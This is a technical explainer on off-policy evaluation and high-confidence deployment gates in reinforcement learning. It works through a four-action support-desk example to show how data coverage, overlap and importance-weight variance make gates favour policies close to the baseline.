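# Data coverage and why statistical deployment gates favor policies close to the baseline

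## What a deployment gate does with logged decisions

A deployment gate is a statistical test that uses records of past decisions to determine whether a new decision rule may replace the one in use. Such a test suits any system that makes the same kind of choice many times, such as which advertisement to show a visitor or how much of a drug to give a patient. The records contain only the results of choices made under the old rule, so nobody knows from them what other choices would have led to. That gap helps explain why the rules that pass tend to resemble the rules they replace.

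The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions from the results of earlier ones. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It can be a neural network or a page of clinical guidance, since a gate uses only the probabilities. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was, such as 1 if the visitor clicked and 0 if not. The *value* of a policy is the average reward it would earn if the operator deployed it.

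The *logging policy* is the one that was running when the operator recorded the data. The *baseline policy* is the one running now, which any newcomer has to match or beat, and the newcomer is the *candidate policy*. An operator who has changed nothing since the data came in has a single rule serving as both logging policy and baseline policy, and it is easy to run the two together. It pays to keep them apart. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating a candidate policy's value from data that another policy produced. (Many papers write "behavior policy" for the logging policy, and "target policy" or "evaluation policy" for the candidate.)

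### Why test on old records

Running a candidate policy and counting the results is the most direct way to learn its value, but if the policy is bad, the people subject to it suffer the consequences. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, list fields where this worry holds back new policies, including news recommendation, patient diagnosis, automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol, and digital marketing. A poor choice of headlines loses some clicks, while a poor dosing rule can injure patients before anyone has enough results to see that it is poor. Estimating a policy's value from existing records harms nobody. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) similarly describes off-policy evaluation as most useful where a controlled experiment with the new policy would be impractical or unethical.

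A firm can use logged decisions to screen policies before a live trial. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes a streaming service that keeps revising the system that picks the main recommendation on its home page. The service evaluates candidate systems on historical data before testing any of them live.

Doctors treating a disease already follow a policy, even if it is unwritten, and an analyst could use their case records to propose another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) calls the new policy safe to deploy only if there is a guarantee, with high confidence, that it is at least as good as the current one. A mediocre policy can therefore pass this test if the current one is worse. The guarantee also depends on the evidence in the records, so even an excellent policy fails if that evidence is too weak. Thomas also wants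 a guarantee because learning algorithms have a reputation for being brittle and needing expert tuning, so the policies they propose often go unused. An estimate of the new policy's value without a guarantee does little to change that, because off-policy estimates vary widely from one batch of data to the next.

### The procedure

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, set the gate out as an algorithm. It runs as follows.

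1. The operator supplies the log. Each entry holds the situation, the action, the reward and the identity of the policy that chose the action, so that the action's probability is known.
2. The operator picks two numbers: a threshold, which is the lowest acceptable value, and δ, the permitted error rate. In their experiments the threshold was an estimate of the initial policy's own performance and δ was 0.05.
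3. The algorithm divides the log. It uses one fifth to search for a single promising candidate policy and sets the rest aside.
4. From the part it set aside, the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value, a number that the true value exceeds with a stated probability. With δ at 0.05 that probability is 95%.
5. If the bound reaches the threshold, the output is the candidate policy. If it falls short, the output is "no solution found", and the baseline policy stays in place.

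Step 3 divides the log because testing several candidates on the same data raises the chance of deploying a bad one. Suppose the operator tests two bad candidates on the same data and deploys whichever passes. Each has up to a δ chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ, and a real search involves far more than two candidates. Choosing a candidate on one part of the log and testing it once on the other keeps the error rate at or below δ. An operator can also bring a candidate from elsewhere and skip the first part of the procedure, provided that nobody used the test data to design it.

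The guarantee depends on the algorithm being allowed to return "No solution found." With too little data, an algorithm that had to name a new policy every time could not keep its error rate low. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) therefore proposes letting algorithms with such guarantees return no solution, after which the operator can go back to the baseline. The message is the same whether the records show the candidate to be worse than the baseline or contain too little evidence to judge it.

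δ bounds the probability, over the random draw of the log, that a policy below the threshold passes. People often misread 1 − δ as the probability that a policy which has passed is good. Thomas illustrates the difference with a deliberately perverse algorithm that returns "no solution found" with probability 1 − δ and a bad policy otherwise. It meets the formal definition of safety, yet every policy it returns is bad. With ordinary gates, too, a large share of the policies that pass can be bad when good candidates are scarce. For example, if 900 of 1,000 candidates are below the threshold and each candidate is tested on its own log with δ = 0.05, up to 45 of the 900 pass on average. If half of the 100 good candidates also pass, up to 45 of the 95 admitted policies are bad.

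Under the same definition, a gate that always returns "no solution found" is perfectly safe, as Thomas acknowledges, because it never admits a bad policy. A low error rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a gate works well. Evaluating a gate also requires knowing how often it admits good policies, and δ sets no minimum for that rate.

All of this assumes that the future will resemble the records. Thomas gives two examples where it would not: a robot whose joints have worn since the data were collected, and a drug to which bacteria have since become resistant. In the second case, the old records would make the drug look more effective than it now is, and a gate could admit a policy that relies on it at a nominal 95% confidence.

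The advertising experiment in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* used a simulator trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website, with up to 20 decisions per user and two classes of advertisement to choose from. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user. The new policy's true value was about 0.086, roughly 12% higher, which could be checked only because there was a simulator. With data from 2 million simulated users under the old policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's value was 0.077. That was barely enough to pass, and Thomas and his co-authors noted that so small a guaranteed gain might not repay the cost of switching. With 3 million more users, the bound rose to 0.0803. The new policy had not changed, but the extra data let the operator count on more of its advantage.

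Recent work applies the same design in new settings. In *InvEvolve* (2026), a language model writes inventory policies, and the system keeps a reference policy unless the lower bound on a new policy's gain over it clears a threshold. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) covers recommenders whose catalogue includes new items, training on one part of the log and checking the threshold on the other. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is less all-or-nothing, because its policies can abstain on individual cases and leave those to a safe default or an expert.

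### A support desk with four actions

In a simplified example, a customer support desk can handle a ticket in four ways, A, B, C and D. All tickets are alike, and each requires one decision. The reward is 1 if the customer's problem goes away and 0 otherwise. The desk has logged 10,000 tickets under its current policy, which is therefore both the logging policy and the baseline policy.

| Action | Share of tickets | Expected number in the log | True success rate |
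|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9,000 | 0.60 |
| B | 9.9% | 990 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1% | 10 | 0.80 |
| D | 0% | 0 | 0.95 |

The baseline's value is the average success rate, weighted by each action's share: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.099 × 0.70 + 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.6101. The desk solves about 61 tickets in 100.

The true rates in the last column favor sending every ticket to D, but the gate can use only the log. The log has 9,000 tickets for A, enough to estimate its success rate to within about one percentage point, and 990 for B, enough to estimate its rate to within about three. It has only about ten tickets for C and none for D. With ten tickets, C would typically show eight successes, but six or ten would not be unusual.

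The gate now evaluates three candidate policies: always B, always C and always D. Their true values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, so all three beat the baseline, the last by a wide margin. The log has plenty of evidence for always B, the smallest improvement, and none for always D, the largest. The example is constructed to produce this pattern, and a desk that had tuned its policy for years might well take its best action most often. But the operator cannot tell from the log which kind of desk it is.

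### Coverage and closeness

Whether a good candidate policy passes a deployment gate depends on its *coverage*, which is how much logged data bears on the actions it would take. Coverage comes in degrees, unlike overlap, the yes-or-no condition that every action the candidate may take had some chance of being logged in the same situation. Gates usually favor policies close to the baseline, mostly because the baseline usually produced the data, so these policies tend to have more coverage.

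A small change to the support desk example separates data coverage from distance to the baseline. Suppose the desk had run an experiment on those 10,000 tickets, picking among the four actions at random, and then gone back to its usual policy. The baseline and its distance from "always D" would be unchanged, but the log would hold about 2,500 tickets handled by D, about 2,375 of them successes. Any reasonable gate would then let "always D" pass.

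*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls off-policy evaluation "a natural deployment gate", states that estimating the value of a particular policy requires data along the path that policy would take. That requirement does not mention the baseline. Douglas and his co-authors show how much the choice of log can matter by simulating a recommender with 10,000 possible items and a target policy that picks among the ten best. One logging policy chose uniformly among all 10,000 items, and the other chose among the ten with the highest imperfectly predicted appeal. A thousand observations from the second log gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from the first. Both logging policies were random, and the uniform one could choose any item, but nearly all its observations were of items that the target policy would never show.

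They also show that if the designer knows the target policy and the success rates in advance, the best log for estimating the policy's value gives a more accurate estimate than a log of the same size from running the policy itself. No operator knows the success rates in advance, and the result concerns the average error of an estimate, not whether a policy passes a gate. Still, it counts against the idea that logged data is useful because it resembles what the candidate policy would produce.

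Closeness to the baseline and good coverage often coincide because the logging policy serves real users while it collects data. Douglas and his co-authors note that firms want to avoid the expense of excessively random choices. Most logs therefore come from ordinary operation under the baseline or a policy near it, and they best cover the actions the baseline chooses often.

A policy that changes little from the baseline can do only limited harm, whatever the log contains. Suppose a candidate copies the support desk's baseline except that it moves one ticket in 100 from A to D. The original log has no data on D, but since A succeeds 60% of the time, D could lower the desk's value by at most 0.006, even if it failed on every one of those tickets. An operator willing to risk a loss of that size (the gate's *tolerance*) could accept this candidate without any evidence that D works.

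## Actions the old policy never took

The support desk has never tried D, and logging more tickets under the same policy would not change that. The log therefore lacks overlap for D. Overlap requires π₀(a | x) to be above zero wherever π(a | x) is, where π₀(a | x) and π(a | x) are the probabilities that the logging policy and the candidate policy take action a in situation x. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call this "full support" in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, and other authors call it "positivity" or "common support". Overlap depends on both policies, so the same log can have it for one candidate and lack it for another. The desk's log has overlap for "always B" and "always C" but not for "always D".

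### Two desks with the same log

Suppose two support desks handle the same kind of tickets with the same policy, which never chooses action D. Actions A, B and C work equally well at both desks, but D would solve 95% of tickets at the first and none at the second. The probability of a log is found by multiplying, for every ticket, the chance that the policy picked the recorded action by the chance that this action led to the recorded result. D's success rate would affect this product only if a ticket had been handled with D, so every possible log has the same probability at both desks, however many tickets it contains.

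A gate's decision depends only on the log, so it admits "always D" equally often at both desks. "Always D" solves nothing at the second desk, so a gate with δ = 0.05 may admit it there at most 5% of the time. The same gate therefore admits it at most 5% of the time at the first desk, where it would solve 95 tickets in 100. A more sophisticated test cannot do better. To admit "always D" more often, an operator needs either new data or an assumption from outside the log that rules out the second desk.

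A log can lack overlap even when it has plenty of records for every action. Suppose a desk sends every billing ticket to A and every technical ticket to B. It may have thousands of records for each action, but it has none of B on a billing ticket, so it cannot evaluate a candidate that uses B for billing. *Exploration Scavenging*, by Langford, Strehl and Wortman, shows that evaluation can be impossible when the logging policy uses information about each case to choose its actions. The paper also gives a method that works when the policy ignores that information, even if the policy is deterministic. For example, a desk that alternates between A and B by order of arrival uses no randomness but still tries both actions on both kinds of ticket.

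Many operators exclude actions on purpose. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, cites clinical guidelines that rule out certain treatments for certain patients, and advertising systems that show some ads only when set criteria are met. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) adds deterministic algorithms, which always take the same action in the same situation. It also describes a partial remedy for operators whose logging policy has varied over time or between individuals. An analyst can treat the different policies as a single mixed policy, which may have overlap where no individual policy did. If the desk used A for billing last year and B this year, the two years of data together cover both, provided that billing tickets have not changed.

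### Why detailed records make overlap harder

When analysts learn from human decisions, correcting for bias can leave them with fewer comparable cases. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look strong, and the records omit how strong each patient looked, the drug will seem better than it is. Analysts usually address this by recording more *covariates*, the features of each case that might have influenced the choice. But as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, more covariates also make the treatment more predictable. If a patient's chart shows that the doctor was certain to prescribe the drug, the records contain no similar patient who went without it.

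D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show how demanding the condition becomes when each patient either gets a treatment or does not. They study *strict overlap*, which requires every patient's probability of treatment to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Many modern estimators need this stronger condition for their accuracy guarantees. The main theorem limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. If the groups are equal in size, η = 0.1, and the covariates are independent with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the gap between the group means, averaged over the covariates, can be at most 2.67 divided by the square root of the number of covariates. That is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 covariates and 0.027 with 10,000. Doctors whose choices depended even modestly on most of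 a long chart would violate strict overlap. The limit is much looser when the covariates are strongly correlated, because repeated measurements of one underlying condition add little information.

Analysts often respond by trimming, which means dropping the cases that were almost certain to be treated or almost certain not to be. D'Amour and colleagues show that this can remove most of the data. If the best possible classifier predicts the treatment from the covariates with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of cases have a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and an analyst who trims to that range has to drop the rest. The estimate then describes only the remaining cases, but a deployed policy would act on all cases.

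These results matter most for logs of human decisions and for automated rules that use many features to choose an action almost deterministically. A system that always gives every action at least a 1% chance has overlap no matter how many covariates it records. Its operator also knows the exact probabilities, whereas an analyst studying doctors' decisions has to estimate them.

### What the log can and cannot settle

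An operator whose log lacks overlap can still learn something about the candidate. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) splits the candidate's value into two parts. One comes from actions the logging policy could have taken in the same situation, and it is *identified*, meaning that enough data would determine it exactly. The other comes from actions the logging policy never took, and the data place no limit on it.

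A candidate that sends half of all tickets to B and half to D has a value of 0.5 × 0.70 plus 0.5 times D's success rate. The first term, 0.35, is identified from the log. The second could be anything from 0 to 0.5, because a success rate lies between 0 and 1. From the log alone, the candidate's value could therefore be anything from 0.35 to 0.85. Its true value is 0.825, near the top of that range, but the desk cannot learn this from its records.

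The same reasoning works for any candidate. Let V₁ be the identified part, let u be the *uncovered share*, the fraction of the candidate's decisions that go to actions the logging policy never took, and let every reward lie between r_min and r_max. Then

V₁ + u × r_min ≤ value ≤ V₁ + u × r_max.

Khan and colleagues present this interval as an analogue of the bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Its width is u × (r_max − r_min), which does not depend on the size of the log. More data make the estimate of V₁ more precise and leave the width as it was. (Their own contribution is to narrow the interval by assuming that similar cases have similar results.)

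The same log could come from a desk where the candidate's true value is at the lower end of the interval, or from one where it is at the upper end. A gate that must keep its error rate below δ at every such desk therefore has to use the lower end as the candidate's value. For the half-and-half candidate, that is 0.35, which is below the baseline's 0.6101, so the candidate fails however long the log is.

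A policy that sends a smaller share of its tickets to D can pass. If a candidate sends a share d to D and the rest to B, the lower end of its interval is 0.70 × (1 − d), which stays at or above 0.6101 as long as d is no more than 1 − 0.6101/0.70, or about 12.8%. With unlimited data, the gate would admit a policy that sends one ticket in eight to an untried action, because B's proven advantage over the baseline is large enough to offset the loss even if D fails every time. The maximum share would rise to 23.7% if the other tickets went to C, whose success rate is 0.80. It would be zero if they followed the baseline's own mix of actions, unless the operator tolerates some loss. With the actual log of 10,000 tickets, a 95% lower bound on B's success rate would be about 0.676, which would reduce the maximum share to just under 10% when the other tickets go to B.

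### How estimators fill the gap

Most off-policy estimators return a single number, so each must assign D some value, and the user may never notice which. The best-known method is importance weighting. The *importance weight* of a logged ticket is the probability of its action under the candidate policy divided by the probability under the logging policy. For the half-and-half candidate, a ticket handled by B has a weight of 0.5/0.099, or about 5.05, because the candidate would use B about five times as often as the desk did. Tickets handled by A or C have a weight of zero. The method multiplies each reward by its weight and averages over the whole log, which gives 0.099 × 5.05 × 0.70 = 0.35. The log has no D tickets, so the calculation treats D as if it always earned zero. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, in general, plain importance weighting misses the candidate's value on average by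 exactly the reward the candidate would earn from untried actions.

Self-normalised importance weighting divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tickets. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, point out that this keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie in that range, but introduces some bias. On the desk's log the weights sum to about half the number of tickets, so the estimate is 0.35/0.5 = 0.70. This is B's success rate, because the method evaluates the candidate as if B had taken D's share of the tickets. The estimate would be the same whether D solved every ticket or none.

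The estimate of 0.70 is above the baseline's 0.6101, so an operator who compared the two numbers would deploy the candidate even at the desk where D is useless and the true value is 0.35. A proper lower bound can prevent this. Kuzborskij and colleagues derive one that multiplies the self-normalised estimate by a factor that falls as the two policies diverge. In this example the factor is about 0.5, which reduces the estimate from 0.70 to about 0.35. They prove their bound only for problems with exactly one right action per situation, so it does not strictly apply to the desk, but the factor depends only on the weights.

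A third approach is to fit a model that predicts the reward of each action and average its predictions. The result depends on how the model extrapolates. If an analyst codes the actions A to D as the numbers 1 to 4 and fits a straight line to the success rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the line predicts 0.90 for D and the candidate scores 0.80. This is close to the truth only because the letters happen to be in order of quality. Another analyst might assign the overall average of 0.61 to any action without data, which gives the candidate a score of 0.655. Both models fit the log, which has no data on D to favor one over the other.

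| Method | Reward used for D | Score of the half-and-half candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain importance weighting | 0 | 0.35 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.70 (B's rate) | 0.70 |
| Reward model, straight line | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reward model, overall average | 0.61 | 0.655 |
| True values | 0.95 | 0.825 |

*Doubly robust* estimators combine a reward model with importance weights, using the logged rewards to correct the model's errors. Sachdeva and colleagues show that this correction applies only to actions in the log. For other actions, the estimator uses the model's prediction unchanged, so despite its name it gives no protection against the model's errors there.

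They tested how this affects learning new policies on two data sets, images and credit card transactions. In the image task, the action was to pick one of ten labels, and the reward was 1 for the right one. They removed any action with a probability below 1% from the logging policy, and varied how many actions this affected. Policies learned with plain weighting got worse as more actions were removed. Doubly robust learning did well on both data sets when its reward model was good, but much worse when they built that model from fewer of the input features. A third method, which limits the uncovered share of the learned policy, did well in both cases. That limit works like the 12.8% allowance above, but they either leave its size to the operator or choose it on validation data.

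### Why zero is a safe guess for rewards

Plain weighting badly underestimates D, but a gate can tolerate an error in that direction. In the appendix to *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is never too high on average when returns cannot be negative. (A return is the total reward of an episode, which may involve many decisions.) The estimate's expected value is a sum over the episodes that the logging policy could have produced, with each return multiplied by the episode's probability under the candidate policy. The candidate's true value is the same sum over every episode that the candidate could produce, so it adds terms for the episodes that the logging policy could never generate, and none of those terms is negative. The estimate is therefore too low on average, or exactly right on average if overlap holds, and any lower bound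 on its expected value is also a lower bound on the candidate's true value.

They make returns nonnegative by rescaling them so that 0 is the worst possible return and 1 is the best. Scoring an untried action as zero then amounts to assuming the worst about it, and plain weighting gives the lower end of the worst-case interval. The penalty can be severe in long episodes, because a single untried action puts the whole episode outside the log. If a candidate makes 20 decisions per user, with a 5% chance each time of taking an action the logging policy never takes, the log covers only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its episodes. Even if the candidate earned the maximum return in every episode, its estimate would be about 0.36.

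Sachdeva and colleagues give a practical reason to be pessimistic about actions the old policy never took. Operators tend to leave out actions they expect to do badly, so an action missing from the log is more likely than most to be poor. The argument is weaker for actions that are missing because they are new.

### When the gate caps harm

The same zero has the opposite effect in a gate that limits harm. Suppose D would mistakenly delete the customer's account on 20% of tickets, while the other actions do so on 1%. The operator records a 1 for each deletion and a 0 otherwise, and admits a candidate only if its estimated deletion rate is at most 2%. For "always D", every ticket in the log has a weight of zero, so plain weighting gives an estimated rate of 0%, and the gate admits the policy despite its true rate of 20%. A confidence bound computed from the spread of the weighted records wouldn't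 prevent this, because the records are all identical and the bound would show no uncertainty.

Under this gate, moving tickets to an untried action always makes a candidate look safer. "Always B" has an estimated deletion rate of 1%, and the half-and-half candidate 0.5%. An algorithm that searched for the lowest estimate would send every ticket to D. The gate has no bias toward the baseline, and it is most lenient toward actions for which the log has no data.

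The fault lies in how the operator coded the outcomes. If the log instead has a 1 for each ticket *without* a deletion, the same limit becomes a required rate of at least 98%. Plain weighting then gives "always D" a score of zero and the half-and-half candidate a score of 0.495. Both now fail, because zero stands for the worst outcome instead of the best. Whether a gate built on plain weighting favors the baseline therefore depends on which outcome its designer coded as zero.

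One experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues has the same structure as a harm limit, though they did not test one. They shifted the rewards in a data set from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0, which does not change how policies rank. The shift made the policies learned with plain weighting much worse. They also give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad policy worth −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its decisions on untried actions that each earn −1, those actions account for −0.6 of its value. Plain weighting leaves them out however much data there is, so it scores the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. If the share of untried actions were slightly larger, the bad policy would score higher than the good one.

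Adding a reward requirement to the harm limit rules out "always D", whose estimated success rate is zero, but it doesn't rule out policies that choose D less often. A candidate that sends 90% of tickets to B and 10% to D has a worst-case success rate of 0.63, which is above the baseline's, and an estimated deletion rate of 0.9%, which is well under the limit. Its true deletion rate is 2.9%. The reward requirement ensures that B's gains make up for any failures to solve tickets, but solving more tickets doesn't restore a deleted account. An operator with both requirements therefore has to apply the worst case to each.

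### Estimating the covered share

The average importance weight shows whether overlap is missing. Over a large log, the weights average 1 if overlap holds, but Sachdeva and colleagues prove that otherwise the expected average is 1 minus the uncovered share. For the half-and-half candidate, the average is about 0.5, so half of its decisions lie outside the log. With 10,000 tickets, the average would usually fall within 0.03 of 0.5. The calculation needs only the two policies' probabilities for the action taken on each ticket, so an analyst can do it without rewards or access to the old policy.

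Self-normalised weighting divides by this average, so the 0.70 estimate does not reflect the missing half. An operator who uses that estimate should report the average weight next to it. The operator can also use the average to correct a harm estimate for the worst case. The half-and-half candidate had an estimated deletion rate of 0.5%, but if the uncovered half of its decisions all led to deletions, the true rate would be 50.5%.

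The check is less reliable for candidates that depend on rare actions. "Always C" has overlap, so its average weight should be 1. But each C ticket has a weight of 1,000, and the log holds only about ten of them. If it held six, the average would be 0.6, and if it held fourteen, the average would be 1.4. An analyst who sees 0.6 cannot tell from that number alone whether the candidate chooses untried actions 40% of the time or the desk happened to log few C tickets. The log would need about 1.5 million tickets for the average to fall reliably within 0.05 of its true value.

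## Actions the old policy took rarely

The support desk's log has only about ten C tickets, so an estimate of the value of "always C" could easily be far off, although an unlimited log would be enough to determine it. An operator can work out how far off the estimate could be by using the importance weights, which show how much it depends on a few records.

### Why the weighted estimate is right on average

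In symbols, a ticket's importance weight is w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x), and the plain weighted estimate from n tickets with weights wᵢ and rewards rᵢ is

V̂ = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / n.

All tickets at the desk are alike, so x drops out. Write r(a) for the average reward of action a. The desk picks a with probability π₀(a), and the ticket then adds w × r(a) on average. Over all actions, the average contribution of one logged ticket is

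Σ π₀(a) × [π(a) / π₀(a)] × r(a) = Σ π(a) × r(a).

The π₀(a) terms cancel, which requires overlap, and the right-hand side is the candidate's value. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the logs the desk might have produced equals the true value.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off on a single log. Each C ticket has a weight of 1,000 under "always C", so a log with eight C successes gives 8 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.80, the correct value. But logs with five or eleven successes are not unusual, and they give 0.50 and 1.10, even though a success rate cannot exceed 1.

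### How many direct trials a log is worth

The usual measure of this problem is the average squared weight, Σ π(a)² / π₀(a). It equals 1 when the two policies are identical and rises as the candidate shifts toward actions that appear less often in the log. Since the weights average 1, their variance is the average squared weight minus 1. Statisticians call this variance the *chi-squared divergence* between the policies.

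The standard formula for effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It gives n if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single ticket has all the weight. In a large log, the summed weights come to about n and the summed squares to about n times the average squared weight. The effective sample size is therefore about n divided by the average squared weight, as Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) explain in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*.

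The table applies this to three candidates, using the log of 10,000 tickets. The first copies the baseline but moves 20 percent of all tickets from A to B, so it uses A on 70% of tickets, B on 29.9% and C on 0.1%. Its average squared weight is 0.70²/0.90 + 0.299²/0.099 + 0.001²/0.001, or about 1.45. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the self-normalised estimate.

| Candidate | Weights of A, B and C tickets | Average squared weight | Effective sample size | Standard error |
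|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points moved from A to B | 0.78, 3.02, 1 | 1.45 | about 6,900 | 0.006 |
| Always B | 0, 10.1, 0 | 10.1 | about 990 | 0.015 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1,000 | 1,000 | about 10 | 0.13 |

For "always B", the effective size is the expected number of B tickets, because the self-normalised estimate is their success rate. Plain weighting is only as accurate as about 320 direct trials, because its result also depends on how many B tickets the desk happened to log.

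The size of a policy change matters less than which action it favors. Moving the same 20 percentage points from A to C instead of B raises the average squared weight from 1.45 to 41 and reduces the effective sample size from 6,900 to about 240, because the log has about a hundred times as many B tickets as C tickets. Yet the move to C would bring twice the improvement of the move to B.

### The sample size an estimate needs

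How large must a log be before the weighted estimate becomes accurate at all? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, give an answer in terms of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

L = Σ π(a) × log[π(a) / π₀(a)].

L is the average logarithm of the weight over the actions the candidate would choose. "The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling" proves that the required sample size is roughly exp(L), provided that the log-weights stay close to their average. The error is small when there are many more samples than that. With far fewer, even the average weight in the sample, which should be 1, is probably too low.

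Every action that "always C" takes has a weight of 1,000, so L = log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and exp(L) = 1,000, which is the number of tickets the desk must handle to expect one C ticket. With 100 tickets, there is a 90% chance that the log has no C ticket and the estimate is zero. With 10,000, the average weight still misses 1 by about 0.25 on average. An estimate starts to work at exp(L) tickets, but a precise one needs many times more.

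Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond exponential tilting* that the threshold is sharpest when the weight is constant, as it is here. Their example is estimating a rare event's probability P by direct sampling, which takes about 1/P samples. They also note that too few samples lead to systematic underestimates, because the records with most of the weight have not yet been sampled.

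The threshold exp(L) is never larger than the average squared weight. The two are equal for "always B" and "always C", but for the candidate that moves 20 points to B, the threshold is 1.17 and the average squared weight is 1.45. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, extends the lower limits on sample size to a family of divergences and compares them. He finds that the average squared weight is the sharper guide whenever it is finite. It can be infinite for continuous choices such as drug doses, if the candidate varies them more widely than the logging policy did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence may still be finite in that case, and he suggests an effective sample size based on it.

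### Weights multiply over an episode

Now suppose each customer needs 20 decisions in a row, and the desk chooses among A, B and C with the same probabilities as before at every step. The probability of an episode is a product over its steps, so its importance weight is the product of 20 single-step weights. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight for an episode is the single-step average squared weight raised to the 20th power.

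For the candidate that moves 20 points from A to B, the average squared weight of an episode is about 1.45²⁰, or roughly 1,650. A log of 10,000 episodes of 20 decisions each therefore has an effective size of about 6, compared with 6,900 when each customer needed one decision. The effective size falls faster for "Always B", to 98 with two decisions per episode, 10 with three and 1 with four.

An operator can also work backward to find how large a change the log could support. If the effective size must be at least half the number of episodes, a candidate could move up to 30 percentage points of probability from A to B when each episode has one decision, 5.6 points when it has 20, and 2.5 points when it has 100. The permitted change per decision is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of decisions, so in long episodes only policies very close to the logging policy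 keep a large effective size.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up over the steps instead of multiplying, so over 20 decisions L is 3.1 and exp(L) is only 22 episodes. This looks far more encouraging than an effective size of 6, but the log-weights now vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of 2.8. One standard deviation either side of L covers everything from about 1 episode to about 350, and the theorem does not locate the requirement within such a range. Three later papers refine it:

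- *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (2024) shows that for some pairs of distributions a fixed multiple of exp(L) is not enough, because the surplus in the exponent has to grow with L itself.
- *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) arrives at the same required sample size and also describes how estimates behave below it.
- *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a simple condition, both necessary and sufficient, that closes the gap around the threshold.

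None of this rescues long episodes. With 200 decisions, exp(L) for the same modest candidate is about 27 trillion.

Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that exponential growth can occur even with *per-decision* weighting, a milder form that multiplies each reward only by the weights up to that step. In their example, an episode has H steps with two actions each, and the only reward is 1, given at the end if the first action was taken at every step. The logging policy picks actions at random, while the candidate always takes the first. On average, only one logged episode in 2ᴴ earns the reward, and its weight is 2ᴴ. With H = 20, a log of 10,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of containing such an episode.

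Self-normalising makes the estimate exactly right once one useful episode appears, but the estimate is zero until then, and the number of episodes needed still grows in proportion to 2ᴴ. This is a constructed worst case. The rate for a real candidate depends on how much it differs from the old policy at each step.

Guo and his co-authors also show that the growth is slower when both policies choose among fixed sub-procedures of at least J steps, known as *options*, and differ only in how often they choose each one. The worst case then falls from 2ᴴ to 2^(H/J). If the candidate changes only one three-step sub-procedure that occurs once per episode, the effective horizon is three, however long the episode is. In their simulated taxi task, with unreliable readings of the taxi's position, three-step options reduced the mean squared error by about a factor of ten. A long procedure is therefore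 no obstacle to a gate if the candidate changes only a small part of it.

### Whole episodes in the log

The multiplication assumed that the logging policy makes each choice independently. Logs from several policies can be much more useful, and a construction in *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) helps show why. It uses imitation learning and does not estimate the learned policy's value. Each step of a T-step corridor offers a safe action and a risky one. A fraction q of the logged episodes come from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest come from a policy that acts safely with a fixed probability at each step. The goal is to learn a policy that gets through the whole corridor without taking a risky action.

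One method gives safe actions more weight at each step and imitates the reweighted data. The learner uses only the current step, so it cannot distinguish the expert's actions from the other policy's safe ones. Haroon and Fleming prove that the extra weight on safe actions must grow in proportion to T. In their simulation, the expert supplied 20% of episodes and the other policy acted safely 70% of the time. Weighting safe actions 20 times as heavily as risky ones yields a policy that almost never completes a 1,000-step corridor safely. A 95% success rate would require a ratio of about 6,200.

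The other method keeps only the episodes that were safe throughout and imitates those. It yields a perfectly safe policy at any episode length, but only if the log has at least one such episode. With an expert in the data, it almost certainly does. Without the expert, only 0.7²⁰ of the 20-step episodes, or about eight in 10,000, would be safe throughout, and at 50 steps a log of that size would almost certainly have none.

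Including episodes from the candidate policy in the log limits the weights used to estimate its value. If a fraction q of the episodes come from the candidate, any given episode is at least q times as likely under the mixture of policies that produced the log as under the candidate. If each episode's weight is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the mixture, no weight can exceed 1/q. With q = 0.2, the effective sample size of 10,000 episodes is at least 2,000 at any horizon.

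### Weighting situations instead of histories

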